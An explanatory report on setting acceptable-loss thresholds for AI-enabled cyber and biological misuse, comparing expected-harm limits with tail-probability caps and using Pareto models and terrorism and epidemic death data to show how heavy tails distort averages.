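# Acceptable-loss thresholds for catastrophic AI misuse when the worst losses are rare and extreme

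## What an acceptable-loss threshold is, and why rare extremes make it hard to set

An acceptable-loss threshold is a limit, set in advance, on how much harm an activity may cause before somebody must change or stop it. The limit can be an average ("no more than $1 billion of damage a year, on average"), a probability ("no more than one chance in 10,000 a year of an attack that kills a thousand people") or both. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used numerical safety limits for decades. Governments and researchers now want comparable limits for artificial intelligence (AI), particularly for cyberattacks and biological attacks that people carry out with AI's help.

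A leading proposal, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), argues that thresholds for both kinds of attack should be based on expected harm, the average harm per year with every possible outcome weighted by its probability. This measure is attractive because a single number, in dollars or lives, covers every kind of attack. But much of the average can come from events that have almost no chance of happening in any particular year, and people know least about those events.

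Misuse here means a person or group using an AI system to cause harm. Examples include a criminal having a model write the code for a ransomware attack, or a terrorist getting laboratory guidance from a model on growing a pathogen. Harm that a system causes on its own, without anyone intending it, is a separate problem.

### From aircraft and reactors to AI

The practice of setting a tolerable level of risk comes from industries in which accidents are rare but very harmful. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in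 a million. Sixteen AI companies took up the idea on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, when they agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose ones). The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the signatories, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, and firms from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below its thresholds.

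The commitments are voluntary and leave the form of the threshold open. In AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company may base its thresholds on a model's capabilities, risk estimates, existing safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it is possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. Governments did not settle the form either. At the close of the summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

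The aviation and nuclear limits each cap the probability of a specified bad outcome. Under such a limit, an aircraft maker cannot justify a somewhat likelier crash by arguing that it would kill fewer people. A limit on expected harm allows that trade, because a loss ten times as large counts the same if it is one-tenth as likely.

### The terms

In safety engineering, risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety standard. A risk threshold is a limit on that combination, and an acceptable-loss threshold is one kind of risk threshold. In Koessler and colleagues' template for a risk threshold, the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a stated amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a stated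 number of percentage points.

A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, used as a stand-in for risk. For example, a company might decide that a model needs stronger safeguards before release if it can break into a corporate network from start to finish without human help. Developers can test directly for such an ability but not for a yearly probability of catastrophe, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk thresholds to help decide where to set them. Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, though, because the same model is more dangerous when there are more willing and competent attackers and defences are weaker.

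Many attacks would happen without AI, so a threshold must specify whether it counts all risk or only marginal risk, which is the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline, such as a world without it. Koessler and colleagues want marginal risk stated in absolute terms, not as a percentage. Heart attacks kill far more people than sharks do, so if both tolls rose by 5%, nearly all the extra deaths would come from heart attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes a weakness of counting only marginal risk, which is that small increases can compound over successive releases into a large total, even when each one looks acceptable. If ten models each add $500 million of expected loss a year, each stays under a limit of $1 billion per model, but together they add $5 billion.

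Suppose that in any given year a hospital chain has a 90% chance of losing nothing to cyberattacks, a 9% chance of losing $10 million and a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. The loss distribution is this full list of possible losses and their probabilities.

Expected harm, or expected loss when the unit is money, is the sum of each loss times its probability. For the hospitals, it is $0.9 million from the middling case plus $10 million from the worst one, or $10.9 million a year. The word "expected" can mislead, because no year costs $10.9 million and 99 years in 100 cost less.

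The exceedance probability is the chance that the year's loss is greater than a given amount. The hospitals have a 10% chance of losing more than $5 million and a 1% chance of losing more than $100 million.

Even in this small example, the rarest outcome accounts for more than nine-tenths of the average loss. If its true probability is 2% rather than the 1% the hospitals' analysts estimated, the expected loss almost doubles, to $20.9 million. Doubling the 9% probability instead would raise it only to $11.8 million. The average is therefore most sensitive to the probability that the hospitals would have the fewest past cases to estimate from.

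For AI misuse, the list itself is missing. *Dark Speculation*, a 2025 paper on AI risk analysis, considers a biological weapon made with an AI system's help. The paper raises the questions of what such a weapon would look like, how probable its creation is, and how the social and economic losses would be distributed if it were created. All three need answers before anyone can compare a model with an expected-harm threshold.

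### Two activities with the same average

This report uses two invented activities as a test throughout. Activity A causes an average of 1,000 independent frauds a year, each costing $1 million. Activity B has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a single attack that costs $1 trillion, and otherwise causes no loss. Both have an expected loss of $1 billion a year.

| | Activity A | Activity B |
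|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Loss in a typical year | close to $1 billion | nothing |
| Chance of losing more than $500 million in a year | practically certain | 0.1% |
| Chance of losing more than $2 billion in a year | practically zero | 0.1% |
| Largest loss from one event | $1 million | $1 trillion |

The frauds are independent, so their yearly number stays near 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 32. In nineteen years out of twenty, activity A costs between roughly $940 million and $1.06 billion. Activity B never costs close to its average, and the standard deviation of its yearly cost is about $32 billion, a thousand times that of activity A.

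A limit on expected loss of $2 billion a year would allow both activities, and a limit of $500 million would rule out both. No such limit can separate them, because their expected losses are the same. This is a defect if the difference between them should matter, and there are practical reasons to think it should. Activity A gives a regulator about 80 frauds a month to watch, so there is time to tighten the safeguards if the number starts to rise. With activity B, the first sign of trouble is the trillion-dollar attack, and by then some releases would be impossible to reverse. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy, and later fixes reach only those who choose to install them. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to models released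 this way.

Real misuse resembles both activities. In Anterola and colleagues' illustrative calculation for cyberattacks, most of the annual harm comes from many low-value events such as phishing and commodity malware, which makes cyberattacks similar to A. They acknowledge that this balance is their modelling choice, not an independent finding. Biological attack looks much more like B. The number of successful sophisticated attacks in modern times is, in their words, "effectively zero", but the harm people fear from one is enormous.

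### Heavy tails

Activity B is an extreme simplification, with only one possible catastrophe of one possible size. Real losses come in all sizes, and whether they behave more like A or B depends on how quickly the probability falls as losses become very large.

Human height is the standard example of a quantity whose extremes hardly matter. If the tallest person on record, who stood 2.72 metres, joined a group of a thousand adults with an average height of 1.7 metres, the average would rise by about a millimetre. No adult will ever be ten times as tall as another, so a moderate sample gives a good idea of the whole population.

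Wealth is different. If one person who owns $100 billion joins a thousand people who own $100,000 each, the average rises from $100,000 to about $100 million, which is far from what anyone in the group owns. City sizes are similar. In a country with one city of 20 million and a thousand towns of 10,000, the city holds two-thirds of the population. The average from a random sample of fifty places would be far too low if the sample missed the city, as it most likely would, and far too high if the sample included it.

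The "tail" is the far end of a loss distribution, where the largest and rarest losses lie. In a heavy tail, the probability of a loss falls slowly as its size grows, so a single event can dominate the total, as in the examples of the billionaire and the metropolis. How heavy a tail must be to make the average unreliable has a fairly exact mathematical answer, given later.

The evidence that losses from AI are heavy-tailed is suggestive at best. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf), warns that if little effort goes into controlling the worst risks, losses could become heavy-tailed, with rare and severe events dominating expected loss. The public record behind this warning ranges from a 2022 case in which an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy to a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits. The cases are becoming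 more serious, but they span only a few years, vary widely, and seldom involve misuse in the sense used here. They also cannot establish the shape of the tail, because nobody has yet observed losses that extreme.

### Three questions

A single year of records is enough to estimate the average loss from activity A to within a few per cent, but ten years of records for activity B will almost certainly show no loss at all. If the true chance of the attack were 1 in 100 a year instead of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be $10 billion instead of $1 billion, but the probability of a decade without an attack would still be about 90%, compared with 99% for the original activity. Ten years of records would therefore barely distinguish two activities when one is ten times as dangerous as the other. Koessler and colleagues regard the difficulty of estimation as the main limitation of risk thresholds,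 and they point out that a company that must stay under a limit has a reason to produce low estimates. For risks like B, it would take a long time for the record of losses to show that an estimate was too low.

More data may not help if the data are of the wrong kind. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models two types of attacker. Profit-seekers do limited damage at the edges of the financial system, while a rare type that wants destruction attacks the system's common foundations. Profit-seekers generate most of the recorded incidents, so an analyst who calibrates the worst case on past incidents will misjudge it. This bias comes from the attackers' incentives rather than the small size of the sample. The result depends on the model's assumptions about attackers and would weaken if profit-seekers sometimes brought down the foundations by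 accident.

Even if the average loss were known exactly, whether to limit it or something stricter would depend on how cautious to be, which is a value judgement. There is a respectable case for limiting the average. Expected harm puts very different dangers into the same unit, so a regulator can hold them all to the same standard and spend safety money where it prevents the most harm. Over a long enough run, A and B also cause the same total loss, and a society rich enough to absorb any single loss might reasonably be indifferent between them. But some losses may be too large to absorb. A trillion dollars is roughly 1% of the world's yearly output, and it would be lost all at once, perhaps by one country or one industry. If the loss is in lives, no number of years without a disaster makes up for it. Insurers are not indifferent either. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* explains that, for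 the same expected loss, they must hold much more capital against losses that vary more, and they charge more as a result.

A cap on the probability of very large losses could replace or supplement the average. If the yearly chance of losing more than $100 billion must stay below 1 in 10,000, activity A passes easily and activity B fails by a factor of ten. For deaths, Koessler and colleagues find that regulators more commonly set several pairs of likelihood and severity than a single expected value. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), an empirically untested framework for evaluating AI systems in use, also separates expected loss from tail loss, though for technical failures rather than misuse. These approaches still require an estimate of how likely extreme losses are. An analyst who wrongly put the chance of B's attack at 1 in 20,000 would approve B under the cap, and also under a limit on the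 average, because the expected loss would appear to be $50 million a year. Any alternative must therefore either require less knowledge of the tail than the average does, or lead to less harm when that knowledge is wrong.

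## How an expected-harm threshold for AI misuse is calculated

To apply a limit on expected harm, analysts must estimate the average damage from attacks that mostly have not happened yet. They split this average into parts, estimate each part separately, and then multiply and add the results.

### Attempts, success and harm

The unit of the calculation is an attack pathway: one kind of attacker using one kind of attack on one kind of target. For each pathway, Anterola and colleagues multiply three quantities:

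expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × average harm per success

In their figures for ransomware attacks on large companies, criminals make 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $4 million. The expected loss is 50,000 × 0.5 × $4 million, or $100 billion a year.

AI can raise any of the three quantities by attracting new attackers, making each attempt more likely to succeed, or increasing the damage from each success. The marginal risk from AI is the expected loss with AI minus the expected loss in a baseline world without it. If AI raised the number of attempts from 50,000 to 55,000 and the success rate from 0.5 to 0.6, the expected loss would be $132 billion, of which $32 billion would be marginal risk.

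The analyst adds up the contributions from all pathways and multiplies the total by an exposure factor, which reflects how openly the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 if anyone can send requests to the model over the internet but the developer keeps the weights. It is below 1 if only vetted customers have access. It can be above 1 if the developer publishes the weights, because users can then retrain the model and remove its safeguards. A regulator would compare the adjusted total with the threshold.

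### Chains of stages and alternative routes

The probability of success is usually the hardest of the three quantities to estimate, because most attacks have several stages and fail if any stage fails. An attack's probability of success is the product of its stages' probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier stages succeeded. Anterola and colleagues give an example of an attack on a company network with seven uncertain stages, whose probabilities range from 50% to 90%. The whole attack has an 8.4% chance of success. If AI raised each stage's probability by a tenth of its value (50% to 55%, 90% to 99%), that chance would almost double, to 16%.

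Some stages have alternative routes, and the attacker needs only one of them to work. If the routes are independent, the chance that they all fail is the product of their individual chances of failure. For example, if two such routes work 30% and 20% of the time, both fail 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.8), so the stage succeeds 44% of the time. An analyst who considered only the better route would underestimate this at 30%. Sometimes an attacker can try only one route, perhaps because a failed attempt would give them away. In that case, the stage in this example would succeed at most 30% of the time.

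### From a test score to a distribution of harm

AI models change much faster than crime statistics, so analysts need a way to get from what a model can do to the quantities in the formula. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a method with six steps:

1. Choose a manageable set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
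2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the stages of the attack and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose tests of AI models whose results are relevant to the quantities.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given test result.
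6. Combine the answers into a distribution of yearly harm.

The tests are benchmarks, which are standard, scored sets of tasks. A benchmark is useful here only if the best models still fail many of its tasks, researchers accept it as a sound measure, and the tasks resemble what attackers do. Experts then estimate the chance that a criminal group with full access to a model completes a certain stage of the attack, given the hardest task that the model can reliably solve. With these estimates for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, analysts can estimate the risk from a new model using its score, without consulting the experts again.

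Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. The experts discuss their answers as a group and then revise them privately. Few people know both AI and the relevant kind of attack, and one scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work.

The last step uses Monte Carlo simulation. A computer randomly picks a value for each quantity from one expert's ranges, calculates the yearly harm, and repeats this thousands of times across all the experts. The result is a spread of possible values for the yearly harm.

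This spread reflects how unsure the experts are about the average harm, not how much harm varies from year to year. If every expert agreed on the exact odds and cost of activity B's attack, the simulation would return $1 billion every time. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total risk when losses have heavy tails, and they recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

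### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

Largely the same team tried the method on nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a state, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, they recruited nine cybersecurity experts, who each made about 50 estimates per round. For the other eight, they had a language model play five different specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

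With the AI systems of late 2025, the expected loss was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it was higher still with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in the two benchmarks. Real models are now close to doing so on one of them, Cybench. The best model solved 55% of its tasks when the team ran its simulations, and Anterola and colleagues put the top score at about 93% by July 2026. In some scenarios most of the added harm came from more attackers, and in others from a higher success rate or more damage per attack.

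In the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI seemed to reduce the expected loss. One reason was that the simulated experts thought the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. The other, which had little to do with AI, was that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, some of which stretched far upwards. Leaving out the highest values lowered the average, and so the expected loss.

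The team also ran the simulated experts on the small-company scenario. Their probability estimates differed from the humans' by less than 6% on average, but their estimates of open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiplied, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total loss was in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The average from the humans' estimates was also above the middle half of the results simulated from them, because a minority of very high values pulled it up. An expected-harm figure can therefore depend heavily on how the estimators treat the top of the range, even for a common crime like ransomware.

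Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. An exceedance curve plots this probability for every amount.

### A worked threshold for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues complete the calculation and compare the result with a limit. Their baseline is the worldwide cost of cybercrime, estimated at $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate comes from a 2026 study by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who reviewed 27 earlier estimates. It includes direct losses, the cost of responding to attacks and spending on defence, but not stolen intellectual property. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, so a baseline built on reported crime would be far lower.

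The authors divide the $500 billion among ten pathways and estimate how much a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add to each if anyone could use it. The largest item is phishing. They assume that there are 80 million attempts a year without AI and that AI adds another 20%, or 16 million. They also assume that 12% of these extra attempts succeed and that each success causes a $10,000 loss, for a total of $19.2 billion. For intrusions into large companies, they use a test in which a model attacks a simulated corporate network in 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten trials, so they set the success rate at 60%.

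| Type of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Yearly harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skill attacks (phishing, email fraud, common malware, ransomware on small firms) | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
| Intrusions into large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| The most sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

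This total, $67.9 billion, is compared with a reference level of $1 billion a year. To reach that level, a developer would have to cut attackers' exposure to the model to about 1.5% of what public access gives them. Publishing the model's weights would double the harm to about $136 billion, while ordinary safety filters would reduce it only to about $39 billion. Limiting access to vetted customers would reduce it to about $0.3 billion, and limiting use to inside the company would reduce it to almost nothing.

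The finding about public access is fairly robust. All the figures scale with the baseline, but public access adds $13.6 billion even when the baseline is $100 billion, the bottom of its interval. The figures include no benefit to defenders, who can also use AI, but if defensive AI cancelled out all the added low-skill harm, about $18 billion would remain. The finding about vetted access is much weaker because its exposure factors are guesses. Vetting is assumed to cut the exposure from low-skill attacks to between 0.1% and 0.5% of the public level. If it cut the exposure only to 2%, these attacks alone would add almost $1 billion.

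The total is too low because, for simplicity, it includes only the harm from extra attempts that AI brings about. It leaves out any increase in the success rates of attackers who were already active. If existing low-skill attackers and corporate intruders had the same improved success rates as new ones, the added harm in those two categories would be about $164 billion instead of about $68 billion.

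The dollar total is also a poor measure of how dangerous one model is compared with another. The authors estimate that a model that never completes the simulated network attack still adds $49.9 billion a year in expected harm, because low-skill crime makes up most of the total. A $1 billion limit would therefore rule out public access to much weaker models too. The authors propose a capability threshold as the trigger for stronger safeguards. It applies once a model given a fixed amount of computing power completes the network attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, and they say it would stand even if the dollar estimates changed.

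### Two problems with the $1 billion comparison

The $1 billion figure comes from SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, where it refers to damage from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues compare it with a yearly total over millions of incidents. They acknowledge this difference and use the figure as a rough marker of scale, not a legal test. But the difference matters for rare catastrophes. Activities A and B both average $1 billion a year, but no incident in A would come near $1 billion, while B's one possible incident would reach $1 trillion.

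Most of the $67.9 billion comes from pathways that resemble activity A. Attacks on critical infrastructure and national-scale attacks together contribute only about $10 million, based on the assumptions that AI adds few such attempts and that nearly all of them fail. Adding activity B as an eleventh pathway would raise the total by $1 billion, or 1.5%. A regulator who saw only the total would hardly notice this trillion-dollar risk, even though it uses up the whole $1 billion allowance by itself.

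The calculation also uses a single value for each quantity instead of the ranges and simulation in the six-step method. Multiplying single values can give the wrong average even when each is a sensible guess. Suppose an analyst has middle estimates for attempts, success rate and harm, and each has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the true value. Multiplying the three estimates gives a central figure for the expected harm. If the errors are independent and lognormal (so a value is as likely to be twice the estimate as half of it), the 90% range runs from about one-seventh of the central figure to about seven times that figure. The average is almost double the central figure because upward errors are larger in dollars than downward ones.

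Multiplying averages also gives the wrong result when the quantities depend on each other. Suppose half of all attempts come from amateurs, who succeed 10% of the time and do $1 million of damage per success, and half from professionals, who succeed 20% of the time and do $2 million. The average success rate is 15% and the average damage is $1.5 million, which multiply to $225,000 per attempt. The true average is $250,000, because the attackers who succeed more often also do more damage.

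### Why there is no number for biology

Anterola and colleagues apply the same structure to biological attacks, measuring harm in casualties, and conclude that there is too little evidence for a numerical estimate. Almost no sophisticated biological attacks are on record, so nobody can observe any of the three quantities, whereas cybercrime researchers can use breach reports and victim surveys to correct a bad estimate.

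Tests of AI models fill only part of the gap. Most measure knowledge and planning, where models score very well. But most would-be attackers fail at stages that require materials and hands-on laboratory skill. In a 2024 study by RAND, a research organisation, attack plans from teams with access to a language model were not significantly more viable than plans from teams with only the internet. In Anthropic's trials, participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on laboratory protocols as those without it. The figure rose to 1.97 with Opus 4.5, and the company judged the next model slightly less helpful. The samples were small and no confidence intervals were given, so these differences may be noise.

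The physical stages offer some reassurance, because a chain can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely stage. The paper describes this protection as temporary, because laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design are making the physical stages easier. Expected harm can also rise sharply while the protection lasts. If one stage has a 1% chance of success and AI raises two others from 25% to 50%, the chain's probability of success stays below 1% but quadruples, and so does the expected number of deaths.

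For biology, the paper only describes a future threshold. It would apply when a simulation based on experts' estimates shows that AI multiplies the chance of success by more than a set amount, such as two, with most of the improvement in the stages that are now hardest. Nobody has yet collected those estimates, so the method cannot yet produce a figure for the kind of misuse that most resembles activity B. It works best for the kind that most resembles activity A.

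### The case for averages

The main advantage of expected harm over other measures is that it can be added across pathways, even when the pathways depend on each other. Suppose two pathways each have a 1% chance per year of causing a $10 billion loss. Each has an expected loss of $100 million a year, and together they have an expected loss of $200 million, whether the two attacks are independent, always happen together or never do. However, the chance of losing $20 billion in one year is 1% if the attacks always happen together, 0.01% if they are independent and zero if they never coincide.

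A regulator who limits expected harm can therefore divide an overall allowance among companies, models or types of attack without knowing how their risks are connected. These connections are among the hardest things to estimate, since a single flaw in widely used software could enable many attacks at once. However, the analyst must count each loss under only one pathway. Criminals use stolen passwords to launch ransomware attacks, for example, so an analyst could easily count the same damage twice. If simultaneous attacks do more damage than they would separately, the analyst must count the extra damage too.

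A common unit also lets a regulator compare thresholds. Some companies define theirs by what a model can do and others by the harm that might follow, and Anterola and colleagues use expected harm to translate between the two. Assigning a monetary value to preventing a death extends the comparison to biological misuse. At $10 million per life, 100 expected deaths a year would count the same as $1 billion of expected cyber losses. A regulator who divides a budget between cyber and biological risks implicitly puts a price on lives, although many people dislike the idea.

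Koessler and colleagues list consistent allocation of safety resources among the arguments for risk thresholds, and averages suit this purpose well. Suppose $10 million could reduce expected losses by either $30 million from phishing or $80 million from attacks on power grids. The money should go to protecting the grids until the next dollar would prevent more harm elsewhere. An average includes every dollar and death, whatever the size of the event, whereas a rule based only on losses above $100 billion would give no weight to preventing a $99 billion loss.

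These are good reasons to use averages for frequent losses, and to compare dangers by their averages when those are reasonably well known. They do not make an unknown average easier to estimate. A separate question is how unstable an average becomes when a few huge losses dominate it.

### Does multiplying guesses add anything?

The product of a dozen expert guesses is arguably still a guess, and errors build up along the chain. If experts overestimate each of seven stages by 20%, the result is about 3.6 times the true value. Independent errors partly cancel out, but experts who read the same reports and share the same view of AI are likely to err in the same direction.

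Splitting an estimate into finer parts can make it less accurate. Murray and colleagues point out that an expert who judges an attack as a whole can draw on a general sense of how often such attacks succeed, including by routes that nobody has listed. Experts who judge small parts may each imagine a different attack, so their combined answers may not describe any attack that could happen. The team therefore stops splitting when it expects another split to add more error than it removes.

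The team defends the method on the grounds that explicit numbers can be checked. If experts disagree about the total, they can use the breakdown to find which quantity they disagree about and how much it matters. A forecast that AI will increase cybercrime tenfold is wrong if losses stay flat, while a forecast of a "significant" increase is almost impossible to refute. In one trial, the team secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario before sending it to a cybersecurity expert for review, and he objected to all three. The trial covered only one reviewer and one scenario, but he would have had much less to object to in a purely verbal assessment.

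The cyber calculation by Anterola and colleagues supports this defence. Because they published their inputs, readers can work out that existing attackers gain nothing from AI in the calculation, and that the most sophisticated attacks account for less than half a per cent of the added harm. They also point out that they estimated the same success rate at 60% from the simulated network and at 8.4% by multiplying the probabilities of success at each stage. Using the lower estimate would reduce the harm added through intrusions into large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

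Doubtful assumptions are easier to find than to correct. Analysts can use crime statistics to identify a bad forecast about phishing within a few years, but identifying a bad forecast about activity B could take centuries.

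## What heavy tails do to an average

A heavy tail can make an average hard to estimate, or even infinite. In the simplest model, a single number, the tail exponent, determines which of these happens.

### The Pareto law

The simplest model of a heavy tail is the Pareto law, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who fitted it to incomes in the 1890s. If m is the smallest loss, the probability that a loss X exceeds some larger amount x is

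P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

The tail exponent, α, measures how fast the probability of exceeding a given loss falls as that loss grows. If the loss is ten times as large, the probability is a tenth as high when α is 1 and a hundredth as high when α is 2.

We can tell when the average is finite by sorting the losses into bands from m to 10m, from 10m to 100m, and so on. Each step up makes the losses ten times as large and divides their probability by 10^α, so each band adds 10^(1−α) times as much to the average as the band below it. At α = 2, each band adds a tenth as much as the one before, and the total quickly approaches a finite limit. At α = 1, every band adds the same amount, and because there are infinitely many bands, the total grows without limit. Below 1, each band adds more than the one before.

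The mean is therefore finite only if α exceeds 1, in which case it equals αm/(α − 1). The variance, which measures how widely losses scatter around the mean, depends on squared losses. Each tenfold increase in loss multiplies the squared loss by 100, so the variance is finite only if α exceeds 2.

| α | Mean | Variance | Chance that a loss exceeds 1,000m | Share of the mean from such losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
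| 3 | 1.5m | finite | 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 2m | infinite | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 3m | infinite | 1 in 32,000 | 3% |
| 1.1 | 11m | infinite | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 1 in 1,000 | not defined |

Losses can have an infinite mean even though every loss is finite. The average of the recorded losses then never settles, because sooner or later a new loss is large enough to drag it upwards. The average of the worst 1% of losses is also infinite, and spreading the losses over many policyholders does not make the total more predictable.

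### An average that the records miss

At α = 1.1 the mean is 11m. Losses above an amount T contribute a share of (T/m)^(1−α) to that mean. For losses over a million times m, the share is 10^(−0.6), or about a quarter, but the probability of such a loss is only 10^(−6.6), or about 1 in 4 million. If m is a $1,000 fraud, about a quarter of the mean comes from losses of more than $1 billion, and a database of 10,000 losses has about one chance in 400 of containing any.

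Most samples therefore give too low an average, like a sample of towns that misses the one big city. When the variance is finite, collecting four times as many records halves the typical error in the average. When α lies between 1 and 2, the error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to n^(1/α − 1), where n is the number of records. At α = 1.1, halving the error takes about 2,000 times as many records.

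### An average that the analyst's cap decides

Suppose that α is 0.5, that m is $1 million, and that an activity causes one loss a year. Half of the losses are below $4 million, but the mean is infinite. An analyst might reasonably assume that nothing can cost more than $1 trillion, and count every larger loss as $1 trillion. With a cap of H, the mean is 2√(mH) − m, or just under $2 billion when H is $1 trillion.

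Another analyst might set the cap at $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, which raises the mean to about $20 billion. The two analysts agree on every recorded loss and on the shape of the tail, yet under a limit of $5 billion a year, the first would approve the activity and the second would refuse it. Half of each mean comes from losses that reach the cap, and only one loss in 1,000 reaches the lower cap and one in 10,000 the higher.

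### Deaths from terrorism

Whether these examples matter in practice depends on the exponent, α, of real losses. To estimate α, analysts usually choose a cut-off above which the tail begins, divide each larger loss by the cut-off, take the natural logarithm of each result, and divide 1 by the average of those logarithms. Most disputes are about where to set the cut-off and whether a Pareto law is the right curve at all.

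In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) used a worldwide database of attacks from 1968 to June 2006, of which 9,101 killed at least one person. These fatal attacks killed just over four people on average, and the largest, on the World Trade Center in 2001, killed 2,749. For the 547 attacks with at least 12 deaths, they estimated a power-law exponent of 2.38. That exponent describes the probability of an exact size, while α describes the probability of exceeding it, so the equivalent α is 1.38. With that α, deaths per attack would have a finite mean and an infinite variance, and halving the error in the average would take about 12 times as many attacks.

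Attacks with chemical or biological weapons seemed to have a much heavier tail, with an α of about 0.5 for deaths and injuries combined. This would be the most relevant figure for biological misuse if it were well supported, but it rests on only 19 events, and Clauset and colleagues acknowledge that the database overstates the size of the largest, the sarin attack in Tokyo.

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) tested whether the World Trade Center attack was an outlier. They removed it from a list of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007, fitted several curves to random resamples of the rest, and calculated the chance that a history of that size would include at least one attack as deadly. A power law (also called a Pareto tail) gave about 30%. A stretched exponential gave 19%, and a log-normal, in which the logarithm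 of the death toll follows a bell curve, gave 11%. When they also let the minimum death toll used in the fit vary, the power-law estimate rose to 35%, with a 90% interval from 18% to 67%.

The power law and the log-normal give probabilities that differ almost threefold for an attack of a size that has already happened. The data were not enough to determine which was right, although the 2007 study had rejected the log-normal. The gap widens for larger attacks because a log-normal tail eventually falls faster than any power law.

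Paddock (2013), in an editorial in the journal that published the later study, reports that other statisticians questioned how that study modelled extremes and whether attacks are independent draws from a single distribution. Clauset and Woodard assume they are, but would not defend that assumption for individual conflicts or very long periods. Their forecast for 2012 to 2021 also depended heavily on how often attacks would occur. The chance of another attack on that scale was 19% to 46% at about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, but 4% to 12% at about 400.

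### Deaths in epidemics, and the shadow mean

Epidemics arguably resemble the worst biological attacks more closely, since a contagious pathogen spreads in much the same way whatever its origin. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) uses data on 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. For the 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, the paper estimates an α of about 0.6, which implies an infinite mean.

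No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so the true mean must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb account for this limit by stretching the scale on which they measure deaths, so that the world's population (7.7 billion in 2020) corresponds to infinity. This changes even the largest recorded toll, that of the Black Death, by less than 1%. They fit an unbounded tail on the stretched scale and then convert it back into deaths. The resulting tail looks like a power law over the range of the records but stops at the world's population.

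The shadow mean is the mean of this bounded distribution. It includes disasters between the size of the Black Death and the end of humanity, which are possible but missing from an average of past tolls because they have never happened. For epidemics above the 200,000 cut-off, the shadow mean is 20.1 million deaths, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million. Over all 72 epidemics, the adjustment raises the average from 4.9 million to 7 million.

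Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same data and found the evidence for a power law inconclusive. A log-normal fitted all 72 epidemics well, whereas his power law fitted only the 43 with more than about 33,000 deaths. As the cut-off rose, the estimated α drifted from 0.34 to 0.45 and, at the highest cut-offs, above 1, whereas it should stay roughly constant if the tail follows a power law. Artificial epidemics that Corral generated from a log-normal showed the same drift, and none of the tests he tried could distinguish them from the real record.

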